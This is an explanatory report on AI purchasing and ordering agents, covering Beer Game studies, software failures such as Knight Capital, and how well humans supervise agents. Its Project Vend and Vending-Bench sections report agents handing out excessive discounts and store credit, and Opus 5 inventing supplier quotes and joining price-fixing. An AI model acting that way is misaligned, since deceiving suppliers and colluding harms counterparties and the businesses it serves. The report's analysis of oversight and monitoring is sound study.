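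For comparison, the researchers used results from 12 student cohorts at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in total. Only seven of the cohorts have results for 25 weeks. They excluded one of these, which had costs of almost $80,000, and one 20-week result of almost $209,000. The student figures below for variation and the worst result come from the six remaining 25-week results.

| Who places the orders | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst result |
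|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Students | 6,739 | about 90% | 14,755 |

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how much costs vary between runs relative to the average. GPT-5 mini's costs were 42% lower than the students' on average, but its worst run cost 28% more than the student average. A company that looked only at the averages would expect to save about $2,800 per game but could instead spend about $1,900 more.

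The students were even less consistent than the agents, and two of the six cohorts did worse than GPT-5 mini's worst run. But the students' results come from different people, while the agents' results come from the same software in the same situation. A company can learn which of its buyers are good, but it can't tell in advance which of an agent's runs will go badly.

Comparing averages also makes GPT-5 mini look too good, because two very bad results raise the student average. The typical student team did slightly better than the average GPT-5 mini run, since four of the six cohorts spent less than 3,927 dollars and the median was about 3,528. The evidence that Qwen-3 4B beat the students is stronger, because its average almost matched the best cohort's 1,582.50 dollars.

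Older models did much worse. GPT-4o mini ran up more than twice the students' costs in the 20-week game, and Microsoft's Phi-4 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. All three models in the table date from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

The paper's headline savings come from the 20-week game, in which the students averaged 3,207 dollars, so they don't fit these 25-week costs. The paper reports that, without extra help, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% relative to the students and Qwen-3 4B by 77%. Applied to the 25-week costs, the first figure would imply a student average of about 5,860 dollars and the second about 6,890. The paper's largest saving, 80%, also comes from the 20-week game and replaces the 67% in the team's earlier article.

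The 25-week student average is also doubtful. The paper reports $6,739, but the six results it lists average $6,239. With the lower figure, GPT-5 mini's saving shrinks from 42% to 37%, and its worst run is 39% above the student average. Neither correction changes who did better on average, but six cohorts are too few to measure the gap precisely.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares different weeks of the same run. To measure reliability, the researchers compared the same week across different runs. With identical demand, an ordering formula would place the same order in week 15 every time, but the agents often didn't. The researchers use the term "agent bullwhip" for the growth of these differences, and measure it from one echelon to the next as a ratio:

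Ψₖ(t) = Varᵣ(qₖ,ₜ) / Varᵣ(qₖ₋₁,ₜ)

Here qₖ,ₜ is the order that echelon k places in week t, and Varᵣ is the variance of that order across the repeated runs. Suppose the retailer orders 6, 8 and 10 cases in three runs, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variance is 4 for the retailer and 16 for the wholesaler, so the ratio is 4. A ratio above 1 means the differences between runs grow at that step.

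The ratios multiply along the chain. If the variance doubles at each of the three steps from retailer to factory, the factory's variance is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the retailer's. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the factory's is about 2.8 times the retailer's. If the retailer's orders typically differ from their average by 2 cases, the factory's differ by almost 6.

Agent bullwhip can also build up over time at a single echelon, which the researchers measure by comparing each week's variance with the previous week's. Qwen-3 4B's orders barely differed between runs when it acted as retailer, differed more as wholesaler, and differed most as distributor and factory. These differences also grew over time, because an early difference of a few cases changes the stock and backlog that the agent bases its later orders on.

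Approving orders one at a time offers little protection against this kind of growth. In the worked example, a buyer at the retailer would probably approve an order for 12 cases after sales doubled, and a buyer at the wholesaler could easily justify ordering 20 in response. By the time someone at the factory sees an obviously strange order, three companies have already placed theirs.

### Variation from demand and variation from the agent

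Orders can vary because customers buy different amounts or because the agent reacts differently to the same situation. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* separates the two with a standard rule of statistics:

Var(q) = Var_D(E[q | D]) + E_D[Var(q | D)]

D is the whole path of customer demand. The first term measures how much average orders differ between demand paths. The second measures how much orders differ between runs with the same demand path, averaged over all paths.

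Suppose an agent orders either 6 or 10 cases when demand is low and either 14 or 18 when it is high, with all four orders equally likely. The average order is 8 cases when demand is low and 16 when it is high, so changes in demand contribute a variance of 16. At each level of demand, orders are 2 cases above or below the average, so the agent adds a variance of 4, for a total of 20. Better forecasts or shared sales data can reduce the variance from demand, but they won't remove the variance the agent adds.

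To isolate the agents' effect, the researchers kept customer demand at exactly 4 cases in every week of every run. Orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and by larger amounts further up the chain and later in the game. All of this variation therefore came from the agents and from how the chain passed their differences on.

The paper also includes a mathematical model of this growth. Each echelon uses a base-stock rule like the one in the example, but with a random error in its target. If demand is independent from week to week, each echelon multiplies the variance it receives by at least

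Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks the target covers and λ is how far the forecast moves towards the latest order. With the example's values of 4 and 0.25, Γ is about 4.1. A company can bring Γ close to 1 by letting its forecast change very slowly, and demand swings then hardly grow. The agents' errors still add up, however. If each of the four agents has an error with variance σ², the factory's orders vary by at least 8σ² even when Γ is almost 1. The model allows negative orders, so the exact figures don't carry over to the game, but it shows why steady forecasts alone may not be enough.

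A common remedy for unreliable language models is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the orders still differed widely between runs. Taking the median answer gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the model has no stable ordering rule, so asking it more times only repeats its mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring beer already on its way.

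That explanation is incomplete, because a mistake that the model makes every time would not cause differences between runs. Close votes may explain those differences. If 40 of 100 answers are to order 8 cases and 39 are to order 16, another 100 answers could easily put 16 ahead, and the chain then amplifies the difference. Voting also takes 10,000 answers per game, with 100 for each of the four agents in each of the 25 weeks.

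More elaborate ways of using several answers don't help consistently either. In *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent played only the retailer, while fixed formulas ran the other three echelons. In one method, several copies of a language model discussed each order before deciding. This method had the lowest cost of the nine tested with DeepSeek-V3 (19,400) but the highest with GPT-4.1 (54,700). Some of that gap could be ordinary variation between runs, but a company that switches models still can't assume the same method will work.

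Small changes to an agent's instructions can matter too. Long's team replaced the goal "minimize total costs" with a more specific one about backlog and holding costs. The team describes the effect on the newer models as negligible, but its 20-week figures show an increase from 2,142 to 2,620 dollars for GPT-5 mini and from 728 to 1,236 dollars for the Qwen model. A company should therefore repeat its reliability tests whenever it rewrites an agent's instructions.

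### Training and budget caps

Two remedies did reduce the variation. One was training the model on the game. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play a group of games, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make the decisions from cheaper games more likely. For example, if three games cost 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 dollars, decisions in the first score about +1.2, those in the second 0, and those in the third about −1.2. The training games used random demand, and the test used the standard jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases.

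The other remedy, a budget cap, limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. The capped model's average and worst run below are calculated from the percentage changes the paper reports.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no cap | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap only | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
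| One shared model trained for all echelons | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training gave the lowest costs, but the cap alone reduced the relative variation just as much. After training, no agent ordered more than 100 cases in any week, even without a cap. Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly, so a company that can do one of these well may not need both.

The researchers trained four models separately, one for each role and each on that role's own costs, and the chain as a whole cost more than with the untrained model. A wholesaler, for example, can save money by keeping little stock and ordering in bursts, leaving the distributor to pay for the swings. Orders became slightly more consistent, but extreme orders remained.

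The researchers tried four ways of scoring decisions and report the best one, which scored each decision by the later costs of the agent that made it. The paper's description of the successful training as learning from system-wide costs is therefore only partly accurate. The clearest difference from the failed version is that a single model learned from all four roles, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents need to be scored on the whole chain's costs. Even the successful version requires cost data from every level of the supply chain, which separate companies may refuse to share.

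The cap is easier to introduce, but the paper gives two figures for how much it reduces Qwen-3 4B's costs, 3% and 22%. The 3% comes from the 20-week game, where the average cost fell from 728 to 708 dollars, but the table behind it labels the model as Qwen2.5 3B. The 22% comes from the 25-week game. The extra five weeks may explain part of the gap, since errors have more time to grow, but if the label is right, the two figures describe different models. The 22% is the better figure for Qwen-3 4B. The 80% saving over the students also appears under the Qwen2.5 label, so it may not apply to Qwen-3 4B either.

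In the 20-week game, the cap reduced costs more for other models, by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's coefficient of variation fell only from 46% to 37%, so even a capped agent can remain unreliable.

The researchers also knew total demand when they set the cap, which no company does. Customers buy 184 cases over the 25 weeks, and the cap was worth about twice that, or 368 cases, if a case costs one unit of budget. A company that expected sales to stay at 4 cases a week would have set the cap at 200 by the same rule. That would have left only 16 cases beyond what customers bought, too few to build up stock for the higher demand. The researchers acknowledge that a cap can be too tight or too loose and that demand is uncertain in practice. The benefits they measured are therefore close to a best case.

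### When one company improves its own agent

The failure of separate training suggests that a company can improve its own results while making the whole chain's worse. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found the same with off-the-shelf models. They ran each version of the game 32 times, with each run covering 20 weeks and customer demand varying randomly between 0 and 8 cases. When they gave a stronger model to only the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that company's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. A stronger model at the retailer helped moderately, and a stronger model at every level helped most.

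A distributor that tested a better agent by measuring only its own costs would therefore call the test a success while its partners paid more. This doesn't seem to happen with every model. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), adding a more capable model to a chain run by Llama agents improved both stability and total performance.

The 32-run study also helps explain why the agents over-order. They gave less weight to cases on their way than to cases on the shelf, as people do, although both should reduce the next order equally. The bullwhip effect appeared with all four models tested, including GPT-5, but a simple formula that tracked recent demand showed no statistically significant effect.

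On average, the agents' orders varied much less than people's. The short conference version of *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without shared information, the average order variance was between 29 and 58 for the agents, and 1,148 and 8,434 in two groups of people. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the people. As with the Georgia Tech students, a few disastrous human teams account for most of the difference in averages. Agents may be more useful for avoiding the worst human results than for beating a competent team.

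Both research groups found that sharing information can help, but they disagree about what to share. In the 32-run study, total cost fell when every agent could see the stock and backlog of all four echelons. It fell from 487 to 407 with the stronger DeepSeek model at each echelon, and from 567 to 412 with GPT-5. Long's team found that sharing information about stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Sharing current customer demand helped more, reducing costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. The two groups used different models and demand patterns, either of which could explain the disagreement.

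Sharing customer sales is probably the safer place to start, since a supplier who sees that customers are still buying 8 cases has less reason to treat an order for 12 as a lasting rise. But it won't solve the whole problem. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that sharing stock information reduced the bullwhip effect among people but did not remove it. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* reports that sharing among some of the companies can bring benefits comparable to full sharing. Partial sharing is easier to arrange when competitors buy from the same supplier.

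### What the game leaves out

The Beer Game has one product, one company at each stage and fixed delivery times. A real wholesaler serves many retailers. If their agents make unrelated errors, some will cancel out, but the errors will add up if all the agents use the same model and misread the same news. The game also leaves out late trucks, promotions and factories that run out of capacity, any of which could make ordering harder. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark results as evidence that agents are ready to make important business decisions alone.

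The agents may also have had an advantage because their instructions named the Beer Distribution Game. Textbooks and websites describe the game in detail, so the models' training data probably covered the bullwhip effect and perhaps the standard jump in demand. Training data would not include a real retailer's sales for the coming year.

For a company deciding what to delegate, the most important omission in the study by Long's team is a comparison between the agents and an ordering formula. Many companies already use such a formula, and the students in the study are much easier to beat. An agent that beats students but loses to the existing software should not place routine orders. It might still be worth letting the agent change the formula's order, as in the tests by Baek and colleagues, because it can read messages and notice unusual events. However, none of these Beer Game studies tested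 that arrangement across a whole chain.

Real companies can also talk to each other, which the game forbids. A brewery that receives an order for 36 cases from a distributor who usually takes 4 can phone and ask why. That conversation won't happen if one agent sends the order and another accepts it within seconds. A supplier could restore the check by having its software hold any incoming order several times the usual size, applying the limits to the orders it receives as well as those it places.

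## What a mistake costs and how fast it spreads

Holding an order several times the usual size costs a supplier a phone call and perhaps a day. Whether that is worth it depends on what the mistake would have cost. A rough estimate needs four numbers:

loss = decisions per hour × share that are wrong × cost of each error × hours until someone stops it

Suppose a delivery company's software makes 6,000 routing decisions an hour, and each wrong one wastes $5 of fuel and working time. (These numbers are invented.) If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the errors cost $150 in half an hour. If a faulty update makes every decision wrong, they cost $15,000 in the same time.

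A single mistaken purchase order could commit the company to spending $2 million, an amount the faulty update would take about 67 hours to lose. The company probably won't lose the full amount on the order, because it can resell the goods. If they sell for 60% of what it paid, it loses $800,000.

The faulty update costs another $500 every minute, so the company should focus on stopping it quickly. The purchase order may cost nothing for several days, while the supplier still accepts a cancellation, but nearly the whole loss becomes final when the goods ship. Checking the order before then is therefore far more useful than reacting quickly afterwards.

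The estimate leaves out some costs. The cost of each error can rise with the number of errors, because one late van annoys a few customers while a hundred can block a depot. Switching off the software also doesn't bring back goods that have already shipped.

### Errors with a shared cause

Two hypothetical routing systems are each wrong 1% of the time. System A makes unrelated mistakes, such as misreading an odd address. System B gets every route wrong in one half-hour out of 100 and makes no mistakes in the other 99. Mistakes cost an average of $150 per half-hour under either system, but A's loss almost never exceeds $250, while B's is usually zero and occasionally $15,000.

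Most real systems fall somewhere between A and B. A standard formula gives the spread in the number of errors:

standard deviation = √( n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) )

Here n is the number of decisions, p is the share that are wrong, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two decisions. For 3,000 decisions and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation is about 5 errors, or $27, if the errors are uncorrelated. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 30 errors, or $152. At a correlation of 1, as in system B, it is almost $1,500.

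The company could easily miss this in a pilot. If it tested system B for 50 half-hours, it would have a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes, and would then conclude that B was better than A.

Ordinary errors can still cost more in total than sudden failures. At $150 per half-hour, system A loses $7,200 a day if it runs around the clock, so two days of its errors cost nearly as much as one of B's failures. But the company can budget for a steady loss and compare it with the cost of paying people to do the work. A sudden failure may cost more than the company has in cash, or produce more wrong routes than the staff on shift can correct. In B's favour, 3,000 bad routes at once are much easier to notice than 30 scattered ones.

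Logistics mistakes could have many shared causes, such as one software update for every van, one forecast for every warehouse, or the same language model at competing companies.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

The clearest account of a fast failure comes from the stock market. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) contains the findings of the US securities regulator, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. They describe this sequence:

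1. In 2003, Knight stopped using one function of its order-routing software but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted how many shares the function had already traded, and didn't test the function again.
2. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. On 1 August, customers' orders began to use the new code. The setting that switched it on had once switched on the old function, so the eighth server ran the old function instead. Without a working count, it kept sending orders that it had already filled.
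4. Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which started the old function there too.

Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades. The average trade involved about 100 shares and lost Knight about $115, so a cap on order size would probably have blocked none of them.

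Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. An account also went far over its $2 million limit, which wasn't linked to an automatic stop or shown on the monitoring screen.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. A warehouse could use the same test. If 212 customer orders come in and the software books 5,000 deliveries, the software should stop automatically. Staff also need to know in advance when to disconnect a system, since trying to repair it while it runs can make the problem worse.

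Knight's experience is also a warning about gradual releases. The company installed the code over several days, but the orders that triggered the fault apparently didn't arrive until the last day. Releasing an update at one warehouse first is a good precaution only if the new code makes real decisions there before it reaches the others.

The speed of the loss, about $10 million a minute, applies less well to logistics, because a completed trade is hard to reverse, whereas a company can often still cancel a purchase order. But physical delay doesn't always help, because long lead times also make a faulty ordering rule harder to notice.

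Large mistakes can also change the conditions a company operates in. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%. A large retailer that orders too much can slow its suppliers' deliveries.

### Goods for a penny: one evening

A new online price takes effect almost at once, but the goods ordered at that price take longer to leave the warehouse. On 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices to match their competitors', cut the price of many products on Amazon's UK site to as little as £0.01. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a loop in which each price cut led to another. That explanation may be right, but two days later it was still unclear whether RepricerExpress had found the cause, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after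 Amazon 1p glitch* (2014).

The fault began at about seven in the evening. In a statement published by ChannelX (2014), a trade site for online sellers, the tool's chief executive said that new prices were correct within about an hour of the first report. Restoring the old ones took several more hours. At 23:08 the company emailed customers that it was still replacing wrong prices, and it did not report that the work was largely complete until early on Saturday.

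Amazon cancelled most of the orders, so the damage depended heavily on how quickly the goods shipped. Sellers who packed their own parcels had a chance to notice a games console being sold for a penny. ChannelX warned that goods stored in Amazon's warehouses had probably begun to ship before anyone noticed. One seller had 1,600 orders by the time he heard about the problem, according to MCV's *Amazon sellers hit by 1p sales glitch*. Go2Games, a video-game retailer, told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for £146.59.

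Fortune puts the largest losses at $30,000, while *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites losses of up to £100,000 at small sellers. Both figures probably come from what sellers said at the time, when some of the orders might still have been cancelled.

The failure affected many of each seller's products at once, so a wide product range offered little protection. It also affected many sellers together because they all rented the same software. A minimum price for each product, stored where the repricing tool can't change it, would have limited the loss. Practical Ecommerce reports that Amazon had recently introduced fields for minimum and maximum prices. One seller commented on ChannelX that filling them in for thousands of products would take weeks. A rough rule, such as never selling below 70% of the purchase price, would be much quicker to apply and would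 still prevent sales at a penny.

### Nike: several months

Nike's problems with planning software developed far more slowly. In 1999 Nike began installing software from i2 Technologies to predict demand and plan production, and connected it to its old systems. CIO's *Nike Rebounds* reconstructs what went wrong by June 2000, mainly from documents that shareholders filed in lawsuits against the companies. The software ignored some factory orders and duplicated others. It also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners could no longer look up what they had asked each factory to make.

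Factories then produced too many Air Garnett shoes and too few Air Jordans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*, Nike made 5 million pairs of spring shoes it had no orders for.

Nike's staff and consultants contained the problem by manually moving data from one i2 program to the other, as often as weekly, and building databases to bypass the parts that didn't work. Nike says it had fixed the faults by November 2000, about five months after they became serious. The financial effects came later because the shoes already existed. CIO puts the lost sales at more than $100 million, but profit is probably a better guide to the cost. Baseline, another technology magazine, reports that Nike earned $97 million in the affected quarter, at least $48 million below its forecast.

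Nike blamed i2 for this, while i2 blamed the way Nike had customised the software. Nike also told CIO that it had not trained its planners well enough. About 200 planners used the system, so people were involved throughout, but they were working with missing data.

Because the surplus was physical goods, Nike could still sell it, and it found buyers for 84%, though presumably not all at full price. In spring 2001, Nike stopped using i2's demand predictions for short- and medium-range planning of its sports shoes. CIO reports that people at Nike now check whether the output of its models makes sense, and rely more on their own judgement for new or volatile products. The experiments with car parts and vending machines support a similar division between models and human judgement.

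Nike was large enough that an executive later called the episode a "speed bump". Knight had serious capital problems after its loss and merged with another trading firm within a year. For a small online seller, £100,000 of stock may be the whole business. A company should therefore compare the worst plausible loss with what it can survive, as well as the average loss with the savings.

### Language models that ran a shop

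None of these three failures involved a language model. The best-known trials of language-model agents in purchasing were much smaller and took place in offices. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the products, set prices, contacted wholesalers and decided when to restock.

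Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money, with the steepest fall coming when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. The agent quoted prices without checking costs and let customers talk it into discounts. It agreed to end the discount codes but brought them back within days. Because one correction did not stop the error, the "hours until someone stops it" in the loss estimate should cover the time until the mistake stays fixed.

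Andon Labs ran similar agents in seven vending machines at several companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It also offered everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $1 during a "Happy Hour". Supplying the goods would have cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue.

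These figures are mostly potential losses, not money Andon Labs lost. When someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent contacted Andon Labs for advice and then cancelled orders. The delay between accepting an order and buying the goods left time for that question. If the agent had been able to pay a supplier immediately, some of these losses might have become real.

The customers were also unusually hostile. Many worked at AI companies and tried to fool the agents every day, which few warehouse suppliers do. Still, a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails will deal with people who want a better price, and some of them will learn which tactics get them one.

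Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up from December, describes a second phase in which the shop improved, with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss. Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most useful changes, but the newer models and better tools arrived in the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A person still had to confirm purchases because the agent had no access to payments.

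Anthropic added a second agent as "CEO" to impose discipline, but this oversight failed. Although discounts fell by about 80%, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed fixing a price now for onions to be delivered in January, neither agent objected until another employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic points out that both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

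Suppose a purchasing agent handles 5% of unusual requests wrongly, and a reviewer misses one mistake in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of those requests go wrong, but if the reviewer is a copy of the agent and misjudges the same requests, the figure could stay close to 5%. Using a different model as the reviewer might help, although models trained on similar text can share weaknesses. A fixed rule, such as a minimum profit margin in the checkout software, doesn't depend on either model's judgement.

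### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation where one mistake can affect months of business. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

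Results have risen quickly. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 in early 2026, against just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87, the highest score at the time, according to the technology site TechFeed. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, was a step back in performance. A company that lets its supplier upgrade the model automatically could therefore get a worse purchasing agent at every site at once.

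Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times what Opus 5 earned. That estimate assumes a skilled player, so it is a poor guide to how an average shopkeeper would do.

The final balance also leaves out some of the harm. In a competitive version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade and email each other. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and took part in price-fixing. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could be illegal but later moved towards similar arrangements. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs.

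In the simulation, such behaviour can raise the score. A real company that behaved this way might be fined or lose a supplier months later, but its monthly profits would look excellent until then. The company should include these delayed consequences in the cost of an error, even if it can only guess at them.

### Compared with people and with waiting

People make expensive mistakes too, and they are involved in many software failures, as Knight's technician was. Much of the money lost through human decisions is lost without any incident. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing software at the fashion retailer Zara that raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot. After Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations. If a retailer with $10 million in annual clearance sales could make the same 6% gain, keeping its old method would cost it about $600,000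 in revenue a year.

For a fair comparison, a company has to add up errors, delay and staff time under each arrangement. Suppose it handles 100 late shipments a year, and a wrong response costs $5,000. Planners working alone get eight wrong, and the agent gets five wrong. A planner who reviews the agent's proposals catches three of those five. Waiting for a person costs $600 in missed sales for each of the 20 most urgent shipments. Once in ten years, the tracking feed breaks and an unsupervised agent books 60 needless trucks for $90,000, or $9,000 a year on average. An automatic stop would limit this to five trucks. All these numbers are invented:

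| Arrangement | Ordinary errors | Waiting | Staff time | Broken feed | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner decides | $40,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $54,000 |
| Agent decides alone | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $9,000 | $34,000 |
| Agent decides, with an automatic stop | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $750 | $25,750 |
| Agent proposes, planner approves | $10,000 | $12,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $23,000 |

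The agent makes five costly mistakes a year and still does much better than the planner alone. The automatic stop removes most of the damage from the shared failure without making anyone wait. Approval has the lowest total cost, but only by $2,750. If the planner catches one of the five mistakes instead of three, that total rises to $33,000, and the agent with an automatic stop is clearly cheaper. On these figures, requiring her approval for every response saves money only if she catches at least about half of the agent's mistakes.

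## Whether a human supervisor can catch a mistake in time

The planner in the last example had 100 late shipments a year and could study each one. Ordering or routing software can make 100 decisions in five minutes. If it makes 10,000 a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. A company with one or two reviewers has to check a sample, let software choose which cases the reviewers see, or accept that they will approve most decisions without reading them.

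### When software chooses the cases

Suppose the software refers 1% of its decisions to a person. Those 100 cases take her 50 minutes, or about eight hours if she spends five minutes on each. How many mistakes she stops depends heavily on which 100 she gets:

share of mistakes caught = share the filter refers × share the reviewer recognises

If 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, a filter that picks at random will refer about one of them to the supervisor. If a better filter refers 60 and she recognises 80% of those, she stops 48. However careful she is, she can't stop the 40 that the filter doesn't refer.

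An agent can also refer cases to a supervisor when it is unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask at the wrong moments. For example, an agent that has misread a lead time of 4 days as 40 may not notice a problem, so it may not ask.

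A company can't determine how many reviewers it needs from an AI system's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. At 10,000 decisions a day and 30 seconds per review, the first system would need eight more hours of human review each day.

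### Why people miss mistakes

A person who has seen the software get hundreds of decisions right will expect the next one to be right too. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. A shift manager who approves stock transfers while drivers keep phoning her is in that position.

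Overreliance can also mean assuming that all is well because the AI agent has raised no alert. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish between incorrect and missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. A planner might approve a needless reroute because the agent proposed it, or assume that no container is late because the agent hasn't flagged one. An approval step can't catch the second mistake, because the agent has given the planner nothing to review.

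Attention also fades when mistakes are rare. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and aircraft, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't effectively watch a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. If one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each will see about one such mistake per shift. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do. A quiet night shift could therefore be as risky as a busy one.

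Some of this loss of attention may be a sensible use of time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model as a reviewer of financial drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the researchers told the model that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. Software doesn't get bored, so the lower stated error rate probably made checking seem less worthwhile. A buyer who believes the agent is nearly always right may check less for the same reason.

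Finally, people lose skills they no longer use. Bainbridge argues that experienced operators may lose their skill after a long time spent only monitoring. The operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. The first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors never had that practice. Similarly, a buyer who has never placed an order herself may not notice that 426 kettles is an absurd quantity.

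### What people do with coding agents

The best recent data comes from programming, which accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show whether users catch mistakes, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless.

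Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

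Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

People did better in a smaller university study, though still not well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic tests, but participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The catch rates in this study and Anthropic's are both below the roughly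 50% that the planner in the last section needed for approval to be worthwhile.

Most participants checked the code, but often in a way that couldn't reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. A planner could test an ordering agent the same way by entering a delivery and an equal return, then checking that the agent's stock figure hasn't changed.

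Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call this result suggestive.

People who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve fewer of its actions and interrupt it more often as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether users catch the mistakes that matter, and 17% of interruptions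 happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

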